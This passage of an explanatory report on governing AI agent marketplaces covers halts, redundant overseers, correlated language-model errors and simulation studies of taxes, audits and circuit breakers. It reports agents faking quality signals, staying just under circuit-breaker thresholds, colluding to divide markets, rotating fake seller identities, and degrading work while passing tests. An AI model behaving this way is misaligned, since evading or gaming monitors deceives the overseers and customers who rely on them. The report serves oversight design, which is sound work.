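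Halts also need to cover more than one platform, because they are as open to leakage as audits are. If the marketplace stops one agent, the agent's operator can start a copy elsewhere. If the marketplace stops all its sellers, honest buyers may overload a smaller platform that was working normally.

Who can order a wider halt depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A single organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. Organisations that share a platform under agreed rules can each stop only their own agents, so they must agree on common halts beforehand. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so nobody can stop the whole system. Failures there can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

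In the shared setting, platforms could copy the rule that US exchanges adopted in 2017. The platform where a job began would decide when work on it resumes, and the others would wait. Platforms would need to recognise when they are dealing with the same job and the same agent, which again depends on reliable identities. The rule would also give one platform considerable power over its competitors' business, so the others would want a time limit or a right of appeal.

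In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to consider adding circuit breakers or changing existing ones, because AI trading could make prices move faster. This advice is easiest to follow on exchanges, which already have common rules and a regulator that can enforce them.

### What a halt does to open jobs and records

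A halt leaves few share trades half done, because a trade either goes through or it doesn't, but it can stop an agent's job partway through dozens of steps. The importer's agent may already have paid one seller for company filings when a halt stops the agent that was going to extract the figures. If the halt outlasts the importer's deadline, the filings are worthless. The consequences are worse if the halt comes after an agent has taken money out of one account and before it has paid it into another.

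The platform can reduce this damage by stopping new jobs and letting agents finish the ones they have started. That suits a flood of orders, where the agents are behaving normally. It would be a mistake if an agent were emptying customers' accounts, because the agent could carry on. For jobs that might need an immediate stop, the platform could hold the money itself until every step is complete and return it if a halt interrupts the job, so that nobody loses money.

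Long halts can also make other controls more restrictive. Jobs stay open during a halt, so the operator's deposit for them stays tied up. Similarly, AgentValve, the payment system, reserves trust until the buyer confirms the work. If a halt prevents buyers from confirming, that trust stays unavailable. Honest agents may then be unable to pay one another when trading resumes, in which case the spending limit would prolong the stoppage.

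Auditors need to know what happened in the seconds before a halt, so the breaker must stop agents from acting without stopping the software that records their actions. It should also save each agent's working memory, since an operator who restarts the agent may erase the instructions that made it misbehave. The halt must last long enough for someone to read these records. Market participants told the SEC that five-minute halts in August 2015 were too short for the underlying shares to settle. A short halt for agents may likewise only postpone the problem if no auditor is on hand.

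Customers will blame sellers for late reports even if the platform caused the delay, so the platform should exclude jobs interrupted by a halt from sellers' ratings. But if it excludes them all, an agent that caused the halt keeps its good score. That agent would then still qualify for lighter treatment under any other control that relies on the score, such as a lower audit rate for well-rated agents. The platform could mark the scores of all the agents involved as out of date until auditors establish which of them was responsible.

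## Do more overseers catch more failures?

A platform can hire a second auditor in case the first fails to find out what caused a halt. The second adds less if both make the same mistakes or if each works less hard because the other is there. Language models will probably do much of this work, and they often make the same mistakes as one another. Researchers know less about how much overseers relax when they share the work, but a study of US bank examiners shows one way that sharing it can weaken oversight.

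### How a shared cause limits the gain

Suppose 1,000 supplier reports contain invented figures and an auditor misses 100 of them, or 10%. If a second auditor also misses 10%, for unrelated reasons, the two together will miss about 10 reports, or 1%.

Now suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports rely on documents that never reached the platform's records. Neither auditor can check these reports, so both miss all 30. Each still misses 100 in total, so each misses 70 of the other 970, and they miss these independently. The second auditor therefore misses about 7% of the first one's 70, or five. Together they miss 35, or 3.5%, and a third auditor with the same weakness lowers this only to about 3.0%.

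Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. Adding more such auditors cannot bring the total below 3%. If the platform instead recovered 20 of the missing documents, two auditors would miss only 1.5%. Different instruments can also fail from a shared cause. For example, a stolen identity can defeat taxes, audit penalties and bans.

Extra overseers also raise more false alarms. Suppose three monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless jobs, for unrelated reasons, and any of them can halt the agent. Together they would wrongly halt about 14% of harmless jobs (1 − 0.95³). The platform could instead halt an agent only when at least two monitors raise an alarm. The table assumes that each monitor misses 10% of harmful jobs. Its "shared cause" column also assumes that 30% of those misses have a common cause.

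| Who can halt the agent | Harmful jobs missed, no shared cause | Harmful jobs missed, shared cause | Harmless jobs halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 14% |
| Two of three together | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

With no shared cause, requiring two votes to halt the agent lets through 28 times as many harmful jobs as letting any one monitor halt it. With the shared cause, it lets through only about 1.5 times as many, and it still prevents nearly all the wrongful halts. Voting therefore weakens protection less when monitors have similar blind spots. It is a poor rule for monitors that look at different things, because the only one with access to payment records, for example, would always be outvoted.

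### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A platform could try to avoid shared mistakes by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models make different mistakes. It used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

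When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% of the time on the other. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

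Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error. These problems may explain part of the agreement, but probably not the agreement between pairs of models that almost never differ.

Such agreement matters when one model grades another by comparing answers with its own. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and the grader also gets 40 of them wrong. The grader will accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. That would happen about 13 times if the two agreed on a third of those 40 questions, and 24 times if they agreed on 60%. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked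 their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's CVs matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms filling the same job, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this figure doesn't measure shared error alone. But an applicant rejected by one model could not count on independent assessments from the other 19.

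Accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity that builds on an older formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two auditors who each miss 10% for unrelated reasons will both succeed or both fail on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of reports. With the missing documents, this rises to 87%, which gives a similarity of (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.28. Unrelated errors score 0 and identical ones score 1. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

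Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own. The correlation between similarity and score, after allowing for the models' accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

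In a comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when each model was compared only with equally capable ones from other developers. This suggests that buying models from several companies will protect a platform less as models improve. However, the models in both studies are far weaker than those of late 2026, and performance on exam questions is a limited guide to how well models detect fraud by other agents.

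A more similar pair of models can also miss fewer failures in total. Two models that each miss 20% of failures for unrelated reasons together miss 4%, while two that always miss the same 3% together miss only 3%. A platform should therefore choose the pair with the lowest joint miss rate, even if another pair is more diverse.

### Do different safety methods fail together?

Using different methods may help more than using different models, but methods that look different can share weaknesses. Goel and colleagues give the example of "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but other researchers found that the two methods work in much the same way.

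Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such overlaps among seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended. They considered seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability, collusion between AI systems, or a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Four of the methods illustrate the range:

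- Training on human ratings rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- Training on AI ratings replaces most of those people with another model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

Their classification implies these overlaps:

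| Pair of methods | Failure conditions in common, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Human ratings and AI ratings | 5 |
| Human ratings and debate | 4 |
| Human ratings and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, which is that a model may learn to behave well in training but not in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two, though nobody has established that debate works in practice or that the methods are compatible.

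The counts are judgements based on theory, not measurements. Two methods that share a condition could fail together, but would not necessarily do so often. The classification is also tentative. For iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, the paper rules out deception and collusion as problems in its table but says in its text that both may occur.

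Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a method with a higher failure rate, provided that it fails for different reasons. This advice holds regardless of the exact counts. If one auditor misses 10% of inventions, adding a second who also misses 10% and can't see the same missing documents leaves 3.5% undetected. Adding one who misses 30% for unrelated reasons leaves 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

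### When overseers rely on one another

The political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) is the classic defence of duplication in government. It opens with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Administrators at the time wanted to eliminate such overlap from public bodies. Pentagon planners, for example, looked for cases where the Navy and the Air Force were each building a fighter aircraft, so that they could choose a single design (Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). Landau objected that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

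People may check less carefully when someone else is also checking, unlike aircraft parts, which work the same with or without a spare. Suppose a lone reviewer misses 10% of failures, and adding a second makes both less careful. If their misses are independent, the pair catches fewer failures than the lone reviewer did once each misses more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 10%. If 30% of their misses have a shared cause, that threshold falls to about 24%.

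Ordinary incentives can produce this result. Suppose every batch of reports contains one invented figure, and a reviewer loses a $20 bonus if that figure reaches the customer. A careful check takes $6 worth of effort and misses the figure 10% of the time, while a quick check takes no effort and misses it 50% of the time. How much the reviewer gains from checking carefully depends on who else is checking.

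| Colleague | Chance that the figure gets through: quick check | Careful check | Value of being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | $8 |
| Careful | 5% | 1% | $0.80 |
| Quick | 25% | 5% | $4 |

A lone reviewer will spend the $6 to be careful, because being careful is worth $8 to them. When there are two reviewers, neither will spend it, whatever the other does, so 25% of the invented figures reach customers instead of 10%. This makes the two reviewers a perverse combination. The platform can fix this by cutting a reviewer's bonus for every figure they miss, even if the colleague catches it. Being careful is then worth $8 to each reviewer, so both are careful and only 1% of the invented figures get through.

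*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a similar problem in government, where agencies choose how much effort to put into a task and may not share the goals of the politician who assigns it. Giving the same task to several agencies can help the politician when none of them shares her goals. It helps less when even one agency roughly shares her goals, because the agencies may then leave the work to one another and achieve less than a single agency would.

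In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear sites, where officials wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that an extra guard might secretly help the attackers, that each guard might leave it to the others to stay alert, and that managers who felt safer might take more risks. To illustrate the second danger, he supposed that one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and that each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points.

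In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that small changes to these assumptions reverse the conclusion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack under Sagan's assumption and three alternatives that Bunn tried.

| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each cuts it by 5% | Each raises it by 20%, from 10% |
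|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn considers Sagan's version the less plausible of the first two, since many facilities use large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think six are useless. He also argues that each guard might become more effective in a larger force. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage.

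But Bunn added dangers that Sagan hadn't mentioned. Facilities that hire in a hurry may skimp on background checks and training, or make existing guards work longer hours, and interviews suggested that some US plants were doing so after 2001. He found no public data on the size of any of these effects and proposed measuring them in mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), a later simulation, supported Sagan's concerns about traitors and relaxed guards but not about managers taking more risks. The simulation relies on assumptions about how people behave, so it can't show how many guards are too many.

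Software that runs a fixed check works the same way after a platform adds a second check. But the operator who pays for the software may switch to a cheaper version, and a language model might check less thoroughly if its instructions mention a later review. A platform could test for this by giving copies of the model the same reports, with and without the mention of a later review.

### Bank examiners who take turns

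Bank supervision provides better data on how overseers with different incentives behave. To reduce paperwork, a 1994 US law encouraged state and federal examiners to take turns inspecting state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should systematically inspect a bank when it is in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two groups' ratings of the same banks on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

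In the 2013 version by Agarwal and colleagues, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. On average, the first federal inspection worsened a bank's rating by about 0.07 points, and the next state inspection reversed about 0.05 of that. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans after federal inspections. Some banks started adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due.

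The banks' later troubles suggest that the tougher examiners were often right. A bank was about 40% more likely to end up in severe difficulty when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, and where states spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency. A weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the banks' difficulties, so the link doesn't prove that leniency harmed the banks.

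Before the rotation, both groups examined these banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar nationally regulated banks whose arrangement did not change, over the eight quarters before and after the rotation began. Once the examiners began taking turns, ratings became more lenient, and banks held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Their expenses also fell, as the law had intended.

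The switch from joint inspections to rotation didn't add an overseer, because both groups had been inspecting the banks all along. If the stricter view had prevailed in the joint inspections, as Agarwal and colleagues assume, rotation halved how often each bank faced it. The result is therefore evidence against replacing a strict overseer with a lenient one every other time, but not against joint inspections. Agarwal and colleagues instead see it as a sign that oversight can weaken when it is shared.

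Simultaneous oversight can also fail if the overseers disagree about when to act. Agarwal and colleagues cite Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight from the bank's two regulators.

### Choosing an extra overseer

On the agent marketplace, a second language model that reads the same report as the first adds little if both rely on the same forged document. A program that looks up the supplier's revenue in an official company register uses different information and a different method, so it can help even if it misses more fabrications than a language model does. Two auditors who depend on the operator's fees also share a reason to overlook failures, as the factories' auditors in Gujarat did.

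The platform can measure how often two overseers miss the same failures by planting invented figures in 1,000 test reports. If each overseer misses 100, an overlap of about 10 reports suggests that their mistakes are unrelated, while an overlap of 35 suggests a shared cause. Staff can then look for what those 35 reports have in common. The same tests show how many failures each overseer caught, so the platform can pay each for its own results. If planted failures look like real ones, neither overseer can safely relax. However, the platform can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of, and the overseers may have more misses in common on new kinds.

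The platform must also decide in advance who acts when overseers disagree. It could let any overseer halt an agent for one minute and have one named person examine the evidence and decide whether to extend or lift the halt. False alarms would do little harm, and nobody could clear an agent just because a more lenient overseer had no objection. The person deciding would need enough time and staff to examine the evidence, or the extra alarms would only add to a backlog of unexamined cases.

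## What have simulations of AI agent economies shown?

In a simulation, researchers can run the same market with and without an instrument, which the owner of a working marketplace can seldom do. Several groups have built simulated economies of AI agents, and one of these, SWARM, contains all four instruments. Most of the instruments made SWARM's agents poorer without making their deals safer. That looks discouraging, but none of the SWARM experiments tested two instruments separately and then together, and most of the agents couldn't change their behaviour in response to a tax or an audit.

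### How SWARM scores a deal

SWARM is short for System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe simulated agents that propose deals to one another and accept or reject them. Instead of labelling each deal good or bad, the software estimates the probability, *p*, that it is beneficial:

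*v* = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*))

Each signal runs from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). Progress measures how well the job went. The rework signal falls each time somebody has to redo the work, and the checks signal falls when a verifier rejects the work or an agent misuses a tool. Engagement is the change in the other party's involvement. A job with progress of 0.8, neutral engagement and perfect scores on the other two signals has a *p* of 0.81. If the seller has to redo it once, *p* drops to 0.71.

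SWARM's measure of harm, toxicity, is the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted deals. It can't fall below 0.12, even if every deal is perfect, and anything above 0.3 counts as a serious problem on SWARM's project page.

Agents can fake some of these signals. SWARM's "deceptive" agents make almost no progress but try to score well on the other measures. A deal that achieved nothing but scored perfectly on those measures would have a *p* of 0.77, higher than the honest job that needed one correction. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the formula needs checking against human judgements.

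Welfare is, in effect, the total of the agents' payoffs. In the baseline market, a beneficial deal gains the parties 2 units of value, while a harmful one loses them 1 unit and others 2 units. With a *p* of 0.7, the parties gain 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 on average, and others lose 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Welfare includes the loss to others only if the rules charge the agents for it. Taxes count as a loss, although somebody receives the money, so a tax lowers measured welfare even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

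Under this accounting, populations in which only 20% of agents are honest have 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones, according to the project page. The page describes this as a measurement artifact that disappears when agents pay for enough of the harm they do.

### Seven simulated markets

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven markets for 20 periods of 15 steps, five times each with different random numbers.

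| Market | Agents | Transaction tax | Toxicity that triggers a halt | Share of deals audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | None | No halts | None |
| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Red team | 4 honest, 4 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
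| Misalignment | 4 honest, 1 cautious, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 2 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Threshold dancers | 2 honest, 3 cautious, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% |
| Collusion | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | None |

Opportunistic agents pursue their own short-term payoff, and adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible. In the governed markets, reputations fade by 5% each period, or by 15% under strict governance, so agents can't keep benefiting from past good conduct.

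Strict governance produced the same toxicity as the baseline (0.300), but welfare was 40% lower (108.5 compared with 181.4). Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that strict governance reduced welfare without materially improving safety.

In the red-team market, the attackers did well at first, and then all dealing stopped. The market's average toxicity was only 0.308 because the average covers only accepted deals, and there were none after that. SWARM's software page describes similar collapses in other runs once adversarial agents made up between 37.5% and 50% of the population. Adjusting the instruments delayed these collapses but didn't prevent them.

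The comparison between the strict and baseline markets doesn't isolate the effect of governance, because the strict market also has one more opportunistic agent and an adversarial agent, and a harmful deal there does 3 units of damage instead of 2. Keeping toxicity at 0.300 with a worse mix of agents might count as a success.

### Changing one instrument at a time

Aiersilan and Savitt also started from the strict market and changed one instrument at a time, leaving the others on. In this selection of the results, an asterisk marks the strict market's own settings.

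| Instrument | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 10%* | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Circuit breaker threshold | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | 0.35* | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |
| Share of deals audited | 0% | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 25%* | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 107 |
| Reputation kept each period | 70% | 0.303 | 108 |
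| | 100% | 0.292 | 118 |

The circuit breaker had the clearest benefit. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, which suggests that the breaker was too loose to have any effect at either level. With a loose breaker, the strict market's population was more harmful than the baseline's. Tightening the threshold to 0.35 made the population safer, lowering toxicity by 8%, from 0.327 to 0.300, but also lowered welfare by 26%.

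With a threshold of 0.20, the circuit breaker made toxicity worse. In a separate check of the scoring formula, honest agents had an average *p* of about 0.74, which means a toxicity of 0.26. That is above the threshold, so the breaker would halt honest agents along with the others.

Audits made almost no difference. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that a low audit rate may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties were too weak. The first explanation doesn't fit the results, because toxicity was just as low with no audits. A more likely reason, which the paper lists as a limitation, is that most of the agents follow fixed scripts and treat taxes, halts and audits as costs without changing what they do. In the reporting model, by contrast, audits work only because they change an operator's choice between reporting harm and hiding it.

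The tax looks worst, since welfare halved and toxicity rose slightly as the rate rose to 30%. But some of the lost welfare is tax revenue. Toxicity is also an average, so if a tax halved the number of deals without changing their quality, total harm would halve but toxicity would stay the same.

None of these runs measures how a tax and audits affect each other. That comparison needs four runs of the market, one with neither, one with only audits, one with only the tax, and one with both. The run without a tax serves as the audits-only case, although it also has a breaker and fading reputations. The run with the tax has both, and the audit results include a market with the 10% tax and no audits. Only the run with neither is missing, and it should need little computing power, since Aiersilan and Savitt ran their main experiments on an ordinary laptop.

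Even a full set of four might reveal little about how a tax and audits interact, because SWARM simply adds the tax, the audit penalty and any other charges to get an agent's total governance cost. With scripted agents, the two can therefore interact only indirectly, for example by changing which agents the breaker halts. If their effects turned out to be additive, that would mostly reflect how the researchers wrote the software.

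### Charging agents for the harm they do

Aiersilan and Savitt tested a tax on harm separately, charging each party to a deal a share of the damage the deal was expected to do to others.

| Share charged to each party | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.315 | 262 |
| 30% | 0.315 | 163 |
| 50% | 0.315 | 97 |
| 100% | 0.315 | −68 |

Each increase of 10 percentage points in the tax rate lowered welfare by 33 and left toxicity unchanged. This is what happens if the software subtracts the tax from exactly the same deals each time.

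Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that charging for all the harm makes the economy unsustainable, but in their formulas a share of 100% charges each of the two parties for all of it, so the same harm is charged twice. At a toxicity of 0.315, an average deal creates about 1.06 units of value and causes 0.63 units of harm. Charging for the harm once leaves a gain of 0.43, while charging both parties in full leaves a loss of 0.20. A correct tax on harm would charge each party half, and welfare at that level is still positive (97). SWARM's own project page describes a share of 50% or more as full pricing.

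The results improved when agents could adapt. A companion experiment combined the harm charge with a changing standard for accepting deals and let agents learn to do better work after a rejection. At a 100% share, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed standard.

This is SWARM's best evidence that a charge can work well alongside another mechanism, but it doesn't establish an interaction effect. The adaptive standard did better than the fixed one at every level of the charge, so part of the gain may come from rejecting bad work, whether or not anyone pays for harm. Establishing an interaction would require comparing the charge's effect under the adaptive standard with its effect under the fixed one, which SWARM doesn't do.

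### Agents that stay just under the threshold

In SWARM, agents called threshold dancers work out how bad their deals can be before the circuit breaker halts them, then stay just under that limit. Unlike traders under the magnet effect, who rush to act before a halt, these agents avoid triggering one. Their market had the highest welfare (355) and the highest toxicity (0.353) of the seven, and it failed the safety criteria in every run.

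The high welfare figure is overstated because it leaves out the damage to others. An average deal in this market creates 0.94 units of value for the parties and does 0.71 units of damage to others. Subtracting the damage reduces welfare from 355 to roughly 89, ignoring taxes and reputation. The same correction reduces the baseline from 181 to about 82, so the two markets have similar welfare.

It is also unclear how close these agents came to the breaker's threshold, because the paper gives it as about 0.35 in the discussion but 0.80 in the listed settings. If 0.80 is correct, the market is better evidence that a loose breaker achieves little than that agents can exploit a tight one.

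The incentive exists in either case, because a breaker with a threshold of 0.35 does not penalize an agent at 0.34. A tax on harm charges for every increase in harm, including those far below the threshold, while the breaker can stop an agent that is willing to pay any tax. The two could therefore be complements. SWARM's threshold dancers faced a transaction tax but no charge for harm, so testing a harm tax together with a breaker would be a natural next step.

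In a related experiment, a simulated agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions while its work got steadily worse. It kept passing every pass/fail test, but SWARM's continuous measures detected the decline.

### Markets run by language models

Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to language models, mainly to test whether the scoring system works on them. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, received scores similar to those of scripted agents. GPT-4o mini was so cautious that it rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades with deceptive sellers. These trials were small and used old models, and they provide little evidence of how models respond to a tax or an audit.

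*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated market where five firms sold the same product for up to 365 days and set their prices daily. Each customer compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the bankruptcies followed price wars in which firms sold below cost.

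Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost, and tested this instruction with customers who compared one, three or five firms. They were testing combinations of two market features, which SWARM's creators didn't do. The instruction is a safety rule for individual agents, and the number of firms that customers compare is part of the market's design.

Letting customers compare more firms' prices, which usually helps them, removed more than half of the safety instruction's benefit. When customers compared three firms, giving the instruction to all five Gemini firms cut bankruptcies from 87% to 7%, a fall of 80 percentage points. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with the instruction, so it can't have lowered bankruptcies by more than 35 points, even if every firm would have failed without it.

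The instruction may also have increased bankruptcies when only some firms followed it. When customers compared three firms, GPT's bankruptcy rate was 67% if no firm had the instruction and over 80% if three of the five did. Firms that keep their prices up may lose customers to those that don't. But each percentage comes from three runs of five firms, so the difference between 67% and 80% is only two firms out of 15.

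The simulation also taxes each firm 5% of its cash every day, on top of $2 in fixed costs. A firm that starts with $500 and sells nothing would last 250 days without the tax but only 51 with it. All of these runs used the same tax rate, so some of the bankruptcies that look like the result of price wars may depend on the tax.

In Agent Bazaar's second market, a single cheat controls several sellers of used cars. When one seller identity's share of good ratings falls below 30%, the cheat replaces it with a new one that starts at 80% and so looks far more trustworthy. The cheat's active identities averaged 40% to 50%. With nine of the 12 sellers under its control, the cheat earned 10% to 17% of all revenue. Telling buyers to be sceptical cut its share of revenue by about 30% when it controlled six sellers. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings throughout, but ordinary buyers didn't make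 full use of that information.

### A ban on collusion, with and without penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied two firms that are run by language models and make the same two products. The firms can earn more by each making a different product, because each then has close to a monopoly. The researchers compared three sets of rules, running each set 90 times across six combinations of models.

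| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| A written ban in the firms' instructions | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5 of 90 (6%) |

Under the third set of rules, a simple program looked for signs that the firms were dividing up the market. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. All six combinations of models colluded less under this system than under either alternative.

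The result supports penalties over an unenforced ban, but it reflects several instruments tested together. The firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover it. Monitoring and notices without fines might have achieved some of the same reduction. Before the main experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested combinations of several settings, such as the timing of credits and the prominence of fines in the notices, but they report results only for the final combination.

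The monitoring program and the measure of collusion also rely on the same two signs, how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. The notices told firms to diversify, and a firm that did so would score better even if customers still paid too much. Profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show whether collusion fell. The prices customers paid would be a better test.

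Some instruments in the bundle may also have worked against each other. Suspending one of two firms leaves the other with a monopoly until the suspension ends. This happened only 12 times, compared with 427 fines, so it probably had little effect on the overall result.

### Do language models respond to penalties as people do?

The firms in the collusion experiment were told to maximise profit, and the fines took their profit away. Agents have reacted differently in other settings. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered those of language models by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Researchers who simulate an economy with such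 agents could wrongly conclude that penalties are useless.

Ruan and Zhang cite a study by Dante (2025) in which five language-model agents shared a common resource. The agents used it with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish those who broke them, but failed when they could only talk. Agreements and punishment seem to be complements here, although confirming this would require testing a group that could punish but not make agreements.

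Evidence from working systems is scarce and hard to interpret. In *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied AITRAP, a platform one of them created, where 22 agents earn credits for contributing to chains of reasoning. On 19 October 2026, the platform replaced a steep tax on daily earnings with a milder one. Two days later, it changed its rewards and how agents chose their next action. The four most active agents' share of activity fell from 97% to 49% in the following days, but nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

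The official rules also differed from the software. The platform announced a tenfold reward for some contributions, but the code gave a bonus only when contributions met several further conditions. Five days after the rewards changed, the platform's rules page still listed the old values, so an agent that read it would have responded to outdated rewards.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure how audits interact with a tax on harm by running many simulated markets and randomly assigning each one to have neither instrument, only the tax, only audits or both.

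The experiment must assign whole markets, because agents affect one another. Suppose a market has 20 operators who together cause 100 units of harm, and researchers tax half of them. The taxed operators cut their harm from 50 units to 30, but the others take over some of their jobs and go from 50 to 65. The taxed half now causes 35 units less than the untaxed half, but total harm has fallen by only 5 units, from 100 to 95. Agent Bazaar reports such a spillover. After Karten and colleagues trained one kind of firm to keep prices stable, the survival rate of its untrained competitors rose from 0% to 68%.

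To respond to the instruments, agents need to know the rules, remember what happened to them, have realistic ways to avoid the instruments, such as hiding harm or moving to another platform, and have time to learn. In the *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation of income tax, language-model workers adjust how much they work for a "tax year" before the planner changes the rates. A tax-and-audit experiment could similarly discard the data from the first part of each run. Because Gemini and Claude produced such different markets under identical rules, each of the four groups should contain the same mix of models.

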